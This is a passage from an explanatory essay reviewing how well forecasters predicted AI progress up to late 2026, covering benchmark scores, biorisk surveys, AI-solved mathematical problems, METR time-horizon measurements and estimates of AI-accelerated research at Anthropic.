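where *p* is the share solved. The log-odds rose from −3.9 to −0.4, and another step of 3.5 takes them to 3.1. The 94% that models reached by September 2026 is much closer to this prediction than to 78%, and there were still three months to go.

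Odds should work better if a test has a few easy problems, many of medium difficulty and a few very hard ones, and models improve at a steady rate. At first models solve only the easy problems and the score barely moves. It then climbs quickly as they solve the medium ones, and slows again near the top. Log-odds turn this S-shaped curve into something close to a straight line. Todd says he had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, not one from 10% to 12%. Doubling is a good approximation when scores are low, but can't continue above 50%. Extrapolating log-odds gives almost the same forecasts at low scores and never gives a score above 100%.

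Odds also allow a fairer comparison of the forecasts above. This table shows how many times the odds of success rose over roughly a year, starting from the o3 scores where there are any:

| Benchmark and starting score | Forecast rise in odds | Actual rise in odds |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, 6.9% | 2.0 times | 13.7 times |
| Cybench, 35% | 3.0 times | 8.5 times |
| OSWorld, 24.5% | 4.6 times | 8.2 times |
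| FrontierMath, 24% | 2.1 times | 2.2 times |
| SWE-bench Verified, 71.7% | 2.9 times | 1.7 times |

The MATH forecast was by far the worst. The forecast for programming was too high, and the one for simple computer tasks was too low by about the same factor, but the error on computer tasks was much larger in points.

The FrontierMath calculation is less impressive than it looks, because it depends heavily on the starting score. If that score is o3's 24% instead of 2%, the same method gives only 58% for late 2026 and adding points gives 56%, both far too low. A forecaster at the end of 2025 would have had to decide whether to count o3's score as the starting point or as part of the progress during the period, and that choice would have affected the forecast much more than the choice between points and odds.

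The test itself also changed. A new version released on 12 June 2026 dealt with errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). Scores rose "across the board", according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). GPT-5.2 had scored about 40% on the old version, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* lists its score on the new one as 67%. Correcting the test therefore accounts for about half of the 54-point rise from 40% to 94%, or about a third if the rise is measured in log-odds. GPT-5.4 Pro, released in the first half of 2026, scored 50% on the old version, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. That version had so many faulty problems that a score of 94% may not have been possible.

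Another possible complication is that OpenAI, which paid for FrontierMath's development, can see all the problems in the main set and most of the solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% of the rest, a difference that chance could explain. Anthropic has no such access, but its model Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the new version in June 2026. OpenAI's access therefore seems unlikely to account for much of the rise.

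Even on the right scale, a forecast can still miss if the rate of progress changes. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capability index, on which the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without reasoning training gained 6 points a year. In early 2025 Todd could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often set his forecasts about halfway between the two. That was sensible given the uncertainty, but the faster trend continued.

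A simple count of the problems that any model had solved at least once might have helped forecasters. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, models had together solved 57% of the FrontierMath problems by October 2025, though no single model was close to that score. When different attempts succeed on different problems, a somewhat more reliable model can score much higher without solving any problem that no model had solved before. Similarly, models had together solved 87% of SWE-bench Verified when the best single score was 81%.

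### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

Some of the most important forecasts concern abilities that could help someone cause an epidemic. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top forecasters. Most expected that it would take until after 2030 for a model to match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The test is a set of written questions about solving laboratory problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that o3 had reached that level by April 2025, within months of the survey.

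Models had overtaken individual virologists even earlier. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* gives an average score of 22.1% for experts answering questions within their own specialities, with internet access, and 43.8% for o3. In SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, the test's makers wrote that they too were surprised to find that models had begun to surpass experts a year before. Until somebody gave the models the test, forecasters expected the next decade to bring a result that models had nearly reached, and models had already achieved a weaker version of it.

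The mistake affects the same experts' estimates of risk. The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3% for 2028, but at 1.5% if a model matched the top team on the test. Anyone who expected that to happen only in the 2030s would have used the lower figure, but the higher one has applied since April 2025.

The AI Digest's readers made a similar error when they gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high during 2025. OpenAI did raise it. Many had doubted that models could give meaningful help to people with only basic training. But the rating is OpenAI's judgement about what a model could enable, and a laboratory experiment in the same year pointed to quite a different conclusion.

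Active Site, a nonprofit organisation, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three core laboratory tasks. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models, some of them with their biological safeguards removed. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict how many would succeed:

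| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The percentages in the last row correspond to about five people in the first group and four in the second. So few successes can't rule out a modest benefit from language models, but the median forecast of 27% would have meant about 20 successes in the second group.

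The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate. People who do a task every week may forget how much beginners get wrong, but only 17 virologists took part, and the differences between groups could be due to chance. The written test and the experiment measure different things, so a model can outscore virologists on questions about laboratory work while a novice using it still fails in the laboratory. Forecasters underestimated models' scores on the written test and overestimated novices' success in the experiment. The experiment used models from mid-2025, and after seeing the results, most forecasters still expected success rates to rise, with a median forecast of 11% by 2030.

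### Did almost everyone underestimate progress?

Todd concluded in October 2026 that nearly everyone had underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months. In his ranking, superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts did somewhat better. He found AI company leaders a little too optimistic, because what they predicted for the next six months tended to take six to 18 months. The results of three of his own five formal forecasts fell within the range he had given, but he greatly underestimated progress in the other two, on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro.

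This is mostly right for test scores, but there are more exceptions than "almost everyone" suggests. The AI Digest's readers were close on two of five tests and too high on a third. Metaculus hosted the same FrontierMath question, *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024). When 15 people had answered, their combined forecast was 65.7%, with a 75% chance that the score would be above 52%. Later, with 22 forecasters, the estimate was 42.4%. The actual score was 40.7%.

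Todd's claim is weaker for effects outside the benchmarks. Like most forecasters, he expected no large effect on employment or the economy by now, and they were right. The AI Digest's readers predicted that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. Revenue is a major exception, because forecasters greatly underestimated it.

The evidence that some groups are better at forecasting is poor. Superforecasters did worst on MATH and MMLU but best on the laboratory experiment, as would be expected if they predict less progress than others for every new technology and do well whenever less happens. Among the AI Digest's readers, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 made higher forecasts than the rest but were no more accurate. The readers as a whole may have done well partly because people who were optimistic about AI were more likely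 to take part, in a year when optimism was correct.

The type of question explains more, since people underestimated most benchmarks and overestimated several things that depend on money, equipment or human attention. The way researchers choose benchmarks may partly explain this. A test that current models already pass is not useful, so a new one usually starts with low scores, which have plenty of room to rise and for which thinking in points is most misleading. Developers then work to raise those scores. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) notes that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years. A forecaster who knew only this would have been wary of predicting 33% on a programming test five years ahead. But this pattern may overstate progress somewhat, because tests on which nobody improves are less likely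 to become leading benchmarks. Some forecasts of test scores were also too high, including ones for programming and the altered pictures.

It is harder to tell how much the forecasting method matters, because none of these exercises had the same people answer the same questions by different methods. The AI Digest showed people the latest scores and asked about a single year, which probably helped. But Steinhardt's contestants also knew the current scores and were predicting less than a year ahead when they missed so badly on MATH.

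The errors are not independent. MATH and MMLU appear in both of the earlier exercises, and a better model usually scores higher on many tests at once. If the four AI outcomes in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and their view of AI would be almost impossible to defend. If the outcomes all depended on a single cause, such as faster progress in general, the chance could be as high as 2.3% (about 1 in 43), the probability they gave the least likely outcome, and they might only have been unlucky.

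Asking more people doesn't solve this problem. In the LEAP forecasts, Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the total variation to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. Averaging removes much of the disagreement, but leaves any error that the experts share. Asking about more tests helps only slightly. If the errors on ten tests have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, they provide about as much information as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or 1.8, independent errors would.

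The dozen or so misses on benchmarks may therefore come from only two or three separate surprises. Using larger models and having them write out their steps contributed to the one in 2022, and reasoning models contributed to the one that began in late 2024. Progress was faster than expected both times, which is some evidence that forecasters have a lasting bias toward underestimating it, but much weaker evidence than a dozen independent misses would be. Forecasters who now raise all their estimates to match the pace of the past two years are relying on a single assumption, and if progress slows, their estimates will be too high on nearly every test at once.

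## Mathematical problems solved earlier than experts expected

Forecasters have also predicted when AI would solve open problems, which, unlike benchmark problems, have no known answers. Some of those forecasts were wrong by decades. Between September and November 2026, AI systems settled several famous open questions in mathematics and computer science. Two years earlier, AI researchers had expected the first such result in about the 2050s.

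### Forecasts made between 2022 and 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest in which secondary-school students write proofs for six hard problems. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. In the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance, and experts had given it an 8.6% chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

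The Millennium Prize Problems are far harder. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each. By 2025, mathematicians had solved one. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports a 2024 survey of people who had published at leading AI venues. According to Todd, their combined forecast was that AI would solve an open problem of this rank in about 2054.

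*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the previous year's edition of the survey, which asked when AI could solve one of a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium problems, "without more input from humans". A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. The forecast was 27 years, or about 2050. The next edition's date was slightly later, even though models had improved a lot in the year between.

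Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and reported the year in which the average reached 50%, so these dates are not the guess of a typical respondent. A late date still leaves some probability for the near future. If the chance were the same every year, a 50% chance by 2054 would imply about a 4% chance by September 2026.

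The forecasts also depended on how the question was phrased. On a different question, about when machines would outperform people at every task, respondents who named years for given probabilities put a 50% chance 17 years away, while those who named probabilities for given years put it 34 years away. But even halving the predicted wait for a solution to an open problem would only bring that forecast forward to about 2039.

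Other forecasters answered questions with easier or harder conditions. For LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts estimated in August and September 2025 the chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially assist in solving one. Their median was 60% for 2040, and Aigazine gives 20% for 2030. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) required an AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. In *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, isinlor (2020) asked only whether AI would solve the next problem before people did.

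| Forecasters | Event | Forecast before September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI could solve a famous open problem without further human input | Even odds by about 2050 |
| AI researchers, 2024 | AI solves a problem of this rank | Even odds by about 2054 |
| LEAP experts, 2025 | AI solves a Millennium problem or substantially assists | 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| Todd | AI solves one | 7% by December 2027 |
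| 17 Metaculus forecasters | AI solves one independently and a journal publishes it | Even odds by December 2035 |
| 230 Metaculus forecasters | AI solves the next one | 38% |

The experts on the LEAP panel disagreed widely. Murphy and colleagues report that a quarter of them gave more than 81% for 2040 and another quarter gave less than 30%.

In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the interviewer remarks that one solved problem out of seven isn't much to go on. Still, one solution in 25 years gives a rough rate of about 4% a year, or 9% over the 28 months from August 2025 to the end of 2027. Todd was more optimistic about AI than most, yet his 7% forecast was slightly below that rate, which covers a solution by anybody.

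### Fluid equations that can break down

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and people use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. For a fluid of constant density they are

∂**u**/∂*t* + (**u**·∇)**u** = −∇*p* + *ν*∇²**u** + **f**, with ∇·**u** = 0.

Here **u** is the fluid's velocity, *p* its pressure (divided by the density), *ν* its viscosity (internal friction), and **f** an external force. The first equation is Newton's second law for a small piece of fluid, with acceleration on the left and forces on the right. The second means the fluid can't be compressed. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly always stays smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. Jean Leray proved in 1934 that solutions exist in a generalised sense, which left that question open.

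On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that fluid flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations can break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the fluid starts at rest and a smooth force acts on it. A vortex forms and spirals inward, stretching and spinning ever faster as it shrinks, while the total energy stays finite. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called it the most important proof an AI model had found up to then, by a significant margin.

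On 28 August, OpenAI started training the model that it says solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem. Four days later, on 1 September, its researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and they set groups of agents to work on all six that remained. "We didn't expect it to solve any," one of the researchers, Noam Brown, said in The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

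Nearly 100 agents first solved an easier problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems, showed them this result, and passed the most useful ideas from group to group. A group of about 10,000 agents completed the Navier–Stokes proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started.

Because of all this guidance, the result may not satisfy the strict wording of the 2023 survey, which ruled out further human input, though it would easily satisfy LEAP's wording.

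The source of the help is also disputed. The rumour concerned Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. They had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and in August had proved that a fluid without viscosity can break down under an external force. OpenAI acknowledges that they proved this first, and maintains that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release. But it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. In a statement quoted by The Pioneer, Buckmaster said he had asked whether the model was trained on their sessions and had not received an answer.

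The external force **f** turned out to be crucial. According to Scientific American, most experts leave it out of the problem because they assumed it would make no difference to whether a flow breaks down. The mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa realised that the force might offer a way to make a flow break down, and Buckmaster and Alpöge built on their idea. OpenAI's proof needs the force too, since a fluid at rest stays at rest unless something acts on it. The official problem allows a force, but the proof doesn't settle whether a flow can break down without one. Some of the experts who expected that flows would not break down may have considered only the version without a force.

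### October's results and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds more AI-generated results, which Todd describes as solutions to important open problems. The number of results makes it much harder to argue that the model had happened upon a problem that was already almost solved, as one could still have argued after the Navier–Stokes proof.

Later that month AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has *n* switches, each on or off, and a list of conditions such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 4 is off, or switch 7 is on". The task is to determine whether any setting of the switches meets every condition. Trying all the settings takes up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps. Better methods had reduced the exponent to a smaller multiple of *n*, but computer scientists proposed in the late 1990s that there is some constant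 *c* > 0 such that every method needs at least 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps in the worst case.

OpenAI released its refutation on 26 October, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). It shows that the exponent can grow more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*. An exponent of *n*/log<sub>2</sub> *n*, for example, would be enough to refute the hypothesis. For a million switches, that exponent is about 50,000, and 2<sup>50,000</sup> steps is still far too many to run in practice. The more famous P versus NP question, whether some method can solve 3-SAT in time that grows only like a power of *n*, remains open.

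Lance Fortnow, a specialist in the theory of computation, wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the result came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. So even on a strict reading of the 2023 survey question, AI seems to have solved a long-standing open problem more than two decades early.

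Computer scientists had been asking whether the hypothesis was true for over 25 years, and most expected that it was. They had used it, or a stronger version that would be false if the hypothesis were, to show that many other problems are hard. For instance, the standard method for finding the number of edits needed to turn one text into another takes time proportional to the square of the texts' length. In 2015, Backurs and Indyk proved that no method could be substantially faster if the stronger version was true.

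Their theorem is still correct, but it shows only that the problem is hard if the hypothesis is true. Because the hypothesis is false, the theorem no longer indicates whether a faster method exists. Researchers now have to check whether some other assumption supports each such result. A forecaster could have carefully estimated the probability that AI would settle a famous question in computer science without ever considering the consequences for methods of comparing texts.

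### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger. Near a large number *x*, about one number in ln *x* is prime. In its simplest form, the Riemann hypothesis is that the count of primes up to *n* never differs from the total this rule predicts by much more than √*n* (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). Up to a trillion, for example, the rule predicts about 37,607,950,000 primes, and there are 37,607,912,018. The difference is about 38,000, while √*n* is a million.

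On 20 November 2026 Alpöge announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, along with a more general version, with Claude. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) reports that by the next day the organisations responsible for Lean had announced that the proof passed their checks, and other mathematicians had run it independently. The checks confirmed that the code states the real hypothesis and exploits no loophole in the software.

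No human-readable account of the proof exists. Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, puts its length at 250,000 pages and reports that mathematicians are trying to understand it. Aaronson expects that to take years. The forecasts in the table did not cover the possibility that people would know a famous statement is true without yet being able to explain why.

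Mathematicians had proved hundreds of results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then ...", and Yates points out that the proof confirms them all. This effect on other work was the opposite of what happened in October.

### Why the forecasts were so late

Todd says he was wrong because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and producing new insights. His expectation was reasonable, because people who set exercises make sure that each has a solution of manageable length. A student therefore knows that a method exists and is probably familiar. Someone working on an open problem doesn't know whether the statement is true, or whether the tools to settle it have been invented.

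In the 2023 survey, AI researchers expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard contest for undergraduates, within ten years. They expected it to routinely find and prove theorems for top journals in 22 years, and to solve a Millennium-type problem in 27. They therefore expected a gap of at least 12 years between competition problems and ordinary research, but only five more years between ordinary research and the most famous problems. The actual gap between Olympiad gold and the Navier–Stokes proof was 14 months.

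In June 2026, 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade AI systems' answers for First Proof, a test of AI on research mathematics. *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (Johnson, 2026) reports that, across four systems, answers to seven of the ten problems passed. The result was a warning of what AI could do in mathematics, but it came too late to inform the forecasts made in 2024 and 2025.

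Forecasters may also have given too little weight to how easily computers can check proofs. If each attempt at a problem independently has a one in 10,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one of 10,000 attempts succeeds is 63%. That is of little use if people have to read every attempt to find a correct one, but a program such as Lean could check them automatically. Automatic checks also let developers reward a model for correct proofs during training. No comparable automatic check exists for a new drug or a theory in history.

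Checking can't be the whole explanation, however. More attempts don't help if a model never has the necessary idea. In the Navier–Stokes case, the agents found their proof first, and another model then took 17 hours to write and verify it in Lean. The Lean check gave people confidence in the finished proof but apparently didn't guide the search.

The comparison with human careers probably best explains the size of the error, because it affects every forecast in the same direction. A person usually learns school mathematics, then wins contests, then publishes theorems, and only a handful ever solve a problem of this rank. Forecasts that order and space the milestones like the stages of a career give dates decades away. But a career belongs to one person, and OpenAI could run thousands of agents at once. If 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have worked 880,000 hours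 in total, or about 440 years of full-time work for one person. The true figure is lower because the effort began with roughly 100 agents. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens on the problem, roughly as much text as a million novels.

Outsiders also based their expectations on the models they could use. The model that produced the Navier–Stokes proof was significantly more capable than OpenAI's best public model and had been in training for just over a week. Brown's remark suggests that even people with access to the new model did not foresee the result.

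### Who expected it

Todd names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few people who predicted the progress in mathematics. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI, called it "pure fantasy". The forecast was reasonable at the time because models had just reached gold level at the Olympiad, and developers could reward correct answers automatically and were spending much more on computation. But none of this pointed to 2026 in particular, and someone with the same facts could sensibly have said 2030. One correct forecast can't show whether Schmidt had judged mathematics well or simply expected everything in AI to go fast.

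On the day of the Riemann proof, a commenter on Aaronson's blog called it "very predictable" and said he had bet another reader that somebody would settle the hypothesis by the end of 2027. The stake was a penny, so the bet is weak evidence of how confident either of them was.

Aaronson himself had better evidence, but only shortly before the proof. At dinner the previous evening, someone asked him whether an AI proof of the hypothesis was still several years away. He replied that one couldn't be sure of such things anymore, though he gave no date of his own. His reason was a partial result that AI had already proved. The error in the count of primes depends on where a certain function, the zeta function, equals zero. Under the hypothesis, all the zeros that matter lie on a single line. If some lay as far as *d* from it, the error could grow roughly like *n*<sup>1/2 + *d*</sup>. AI had shown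 that *d* is at most 3/8, which according to Aaronson already gave most of what the full hypothesis implies for number theory.

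## Software agents on benchmarks and inside AI companies

Computers can check many programs automatically, much as they check formal proofs, and developers have trained models heavily on programming too. Agents that program well can help build the next models, so AI forecasters watch this skill more closely than any other. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes the measure they use most.

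### How METR measures a time horizon

Scores on different benchmarks have no common scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses human working time as one. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The model itself usually works several times faster than they do.

Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks. In one of the shortest, the model picks out a certain type of file from four file names, which takes a person three seconds. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour, and making a financial program 30 times faster takes eight hours. The researchers timed skilled people on most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts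 as two hours. David Rein, one of the researchers, explained in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) that this keeps one very slow person from dominating the figure.

Each model then tries each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*β*</sup>)

Here *t* is the task's length, *h* is the model's 50% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, the length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, is *h* × (1/4)<sup>1/*β*</sup>. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were about one-fifth as long as 50% horizons, which corresponds to a *β* of about 0.86. A model with a 50% horizon of ten hours would then have an 80% horizon of about two hours.

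"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks", a paper from METR, estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model of early 2025, had a 50% success rate on tasks that take human experts around 50 minutes. It also found that this task length, which it calls the time horizon, had doubled about every seven months since 2019 for the leading models.

The people who were timed on the tasks were new to the code. In a small side experiment on METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix problems than its maintainers did. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore recommends treating a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer.

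### Why the estimate became unreliable

To find where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that it fails as well as plenty that it passes. By early 2026 there were about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and the best models could do most of the long ones. METR (2026) recalculated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model that March, under different assumptions:

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
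|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 7 hours |
| Pretend it never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes | 9 hours |
| Count no task as longer than 8 hours | 10 to 11 hours |
| Correct for errors in the task lengths (very rough) | About 8 hours |

Giving the model credit for more successes on easy tasks lowers its horizon, because a few failures on tasks that should be trivial flatten the fitted curve, which then takes longer to fall to 50%. The drop to 7 hours comes almost entirely from a handful of machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks.

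The official 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Small sample sizes had been a problem from the start. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours, yet its estimated horizon was only 59 minutes because it solved none of those lasting two to four hours.

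The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler, found that allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people changed the doubling time by less than 10%, while a systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. But a steady doubling time doesn't mean that the difficulty of the tasks models can do rises steadily. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for models, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

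### Cotra's two forecasts for 2026

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest 50% horizon of any model would be 24 hours at the end of the year. A model's 50% horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that the model can complete half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon at the time, about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra raised this to 24 because recent growth looked faster. Seven weeks later, by then working at METR, she called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

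| Date in 2026 | Forecast or measurement | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 14 January | Cotra's forecast for the end of the year | 24 hours (15 to 40 as the middle 60%) |
| February | METR's measurement of Opus 4.6 | 12 hours (5.3 to 66) |
| 5 March | Cotra's new guess for the end of the year | More than 100 hours |
| 20 November | METR's measurement of public models on new tasks | Up to 27 hours |

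Cotra knew that the February figure was noisy. She was more impressed that Opus 4.6 had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours, and that agents had written programs that would take one person weeks or months, such as a C compiler. She thought that after ten more months of such progress, agents were unlikely to still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks. She also suspected that time horizons would stop being a useful measure beyond a few weeks, because most long projects are made up of shorter ones. An agent that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage a project of any size, though she thought this probably wouldn't fully work.

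The November figure comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used new, harder tasks with checkable answers and found that horizons doubled about every 3.6 months. The January forecast appears to have been very good, and the March forecast about four times too high. Even if horizons keep growing at that pace until 31 December, they will reach only about 35 hours, which is still within Cotra's January range.

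However, the two task sets differ. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, 27 hours in November implies about 5 hours in February, but the February measurement was 12. Either the new tasks are harder for models than old tasks of the same length, or the February measurement was too high. Its uncertainty interval was wide enough that measurement error could explain nearly all of the difference.

The January forecast also assumed too slow a trend. Going from 5 hours to 24 in a year means doubling about every five months. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, a true five-hour horizon in January would grow to about 46 hours by the end of December. Cotra may therefore have got the right number partly because a stricter set of tasks offset her underestimate of the pace. Her March guess looks like an overreaction to one model, though it can't be scored strictly because it was about tasks like the old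 ones, and nobody can measure horizons that long on the old set.

### METR's study of Anthropic

A time horizon does not directly measure how much agents speed up research, because the speedup also depends on how long people spend writing prompts, waiting and checking the results (METR, 2026). METR staff therefore worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026, where they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data.

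METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI.

The main public evidence that Anthropic's models are improving faster than before is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% interval was 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included every developer's models, the estimate was only 1.4. One possible reason for the difference is that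 Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth.

Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and it redacted most of the evidence for the 80% figure that METR found most informative. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration, though it thought factors other than AI had probably helped to start it in late 2025.

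Some readers of the public graph saw a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, and otherwise no change in pace. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the data supported this reading when it covered only public models, but not once METR added unreleased ones. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a sceptical LessWrong user redrew the graph and found both a jump and faster growth afterwards, at 1.63 times the earlier rate.

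Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. A model's capabilities depend on how much computation goes into training and how efficiently the training uses it, and researchers mainly affect the efficiency. If efficiency accounted for half of earlier progress and computation keeps growing as before, efficiency must improve three times as fast to double the total pace. Researchers also need computation for experiments. If progress in efficiency is proportional to the square root of labour and to the square root of experiments, tripling it with the same experiments takes nine times the labour. Cotra put the figure at perhaps ten, because the easiest ideas run out sooner at a faster pace. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12.

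Square roots like this one are assumed for convenience rather than measured, and people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. But the calculation shows that METR's estimate is a bigger claim than it first appears.

### The AI Futures Project and its scenario

The forecasting group most affected was the AI Futures Project. In 2025 it had published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and then improves itself very rapidly. The group's members had since moved their forecasts later. As recently as August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, the member with the earliest forecast, gave only even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. The group uses this term to mean, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

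In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues converted METR's estimate into a speed-up of 1.7 times (about 2<sup>0.8</sup>) due to AI alone. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All of them now expect the superhuman researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

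The group scores its old scenario as five months too slow on this one quantity, an unusual result for a forecast that many people had dismissed as far too fast and that its own writers had partly abandoned. But that score relies on METR's central figure. At the bottom of METR's range, a total speed-up of 1.3, the same conversion gives a speed-up of about 1.2 due to AI. That is within the 1.15 to 1.3 that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected for the year, though his forecast would be far too low if the top of METR's range is right.

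Lifland and colleagues also tried several simpler extrapolations, most of which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Several of these use the same recent data from Anthropic, including its staff's reports of their own productivity, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. If that data overstates the speed-up, most of the dates are too early.

### Naam's case against the charts

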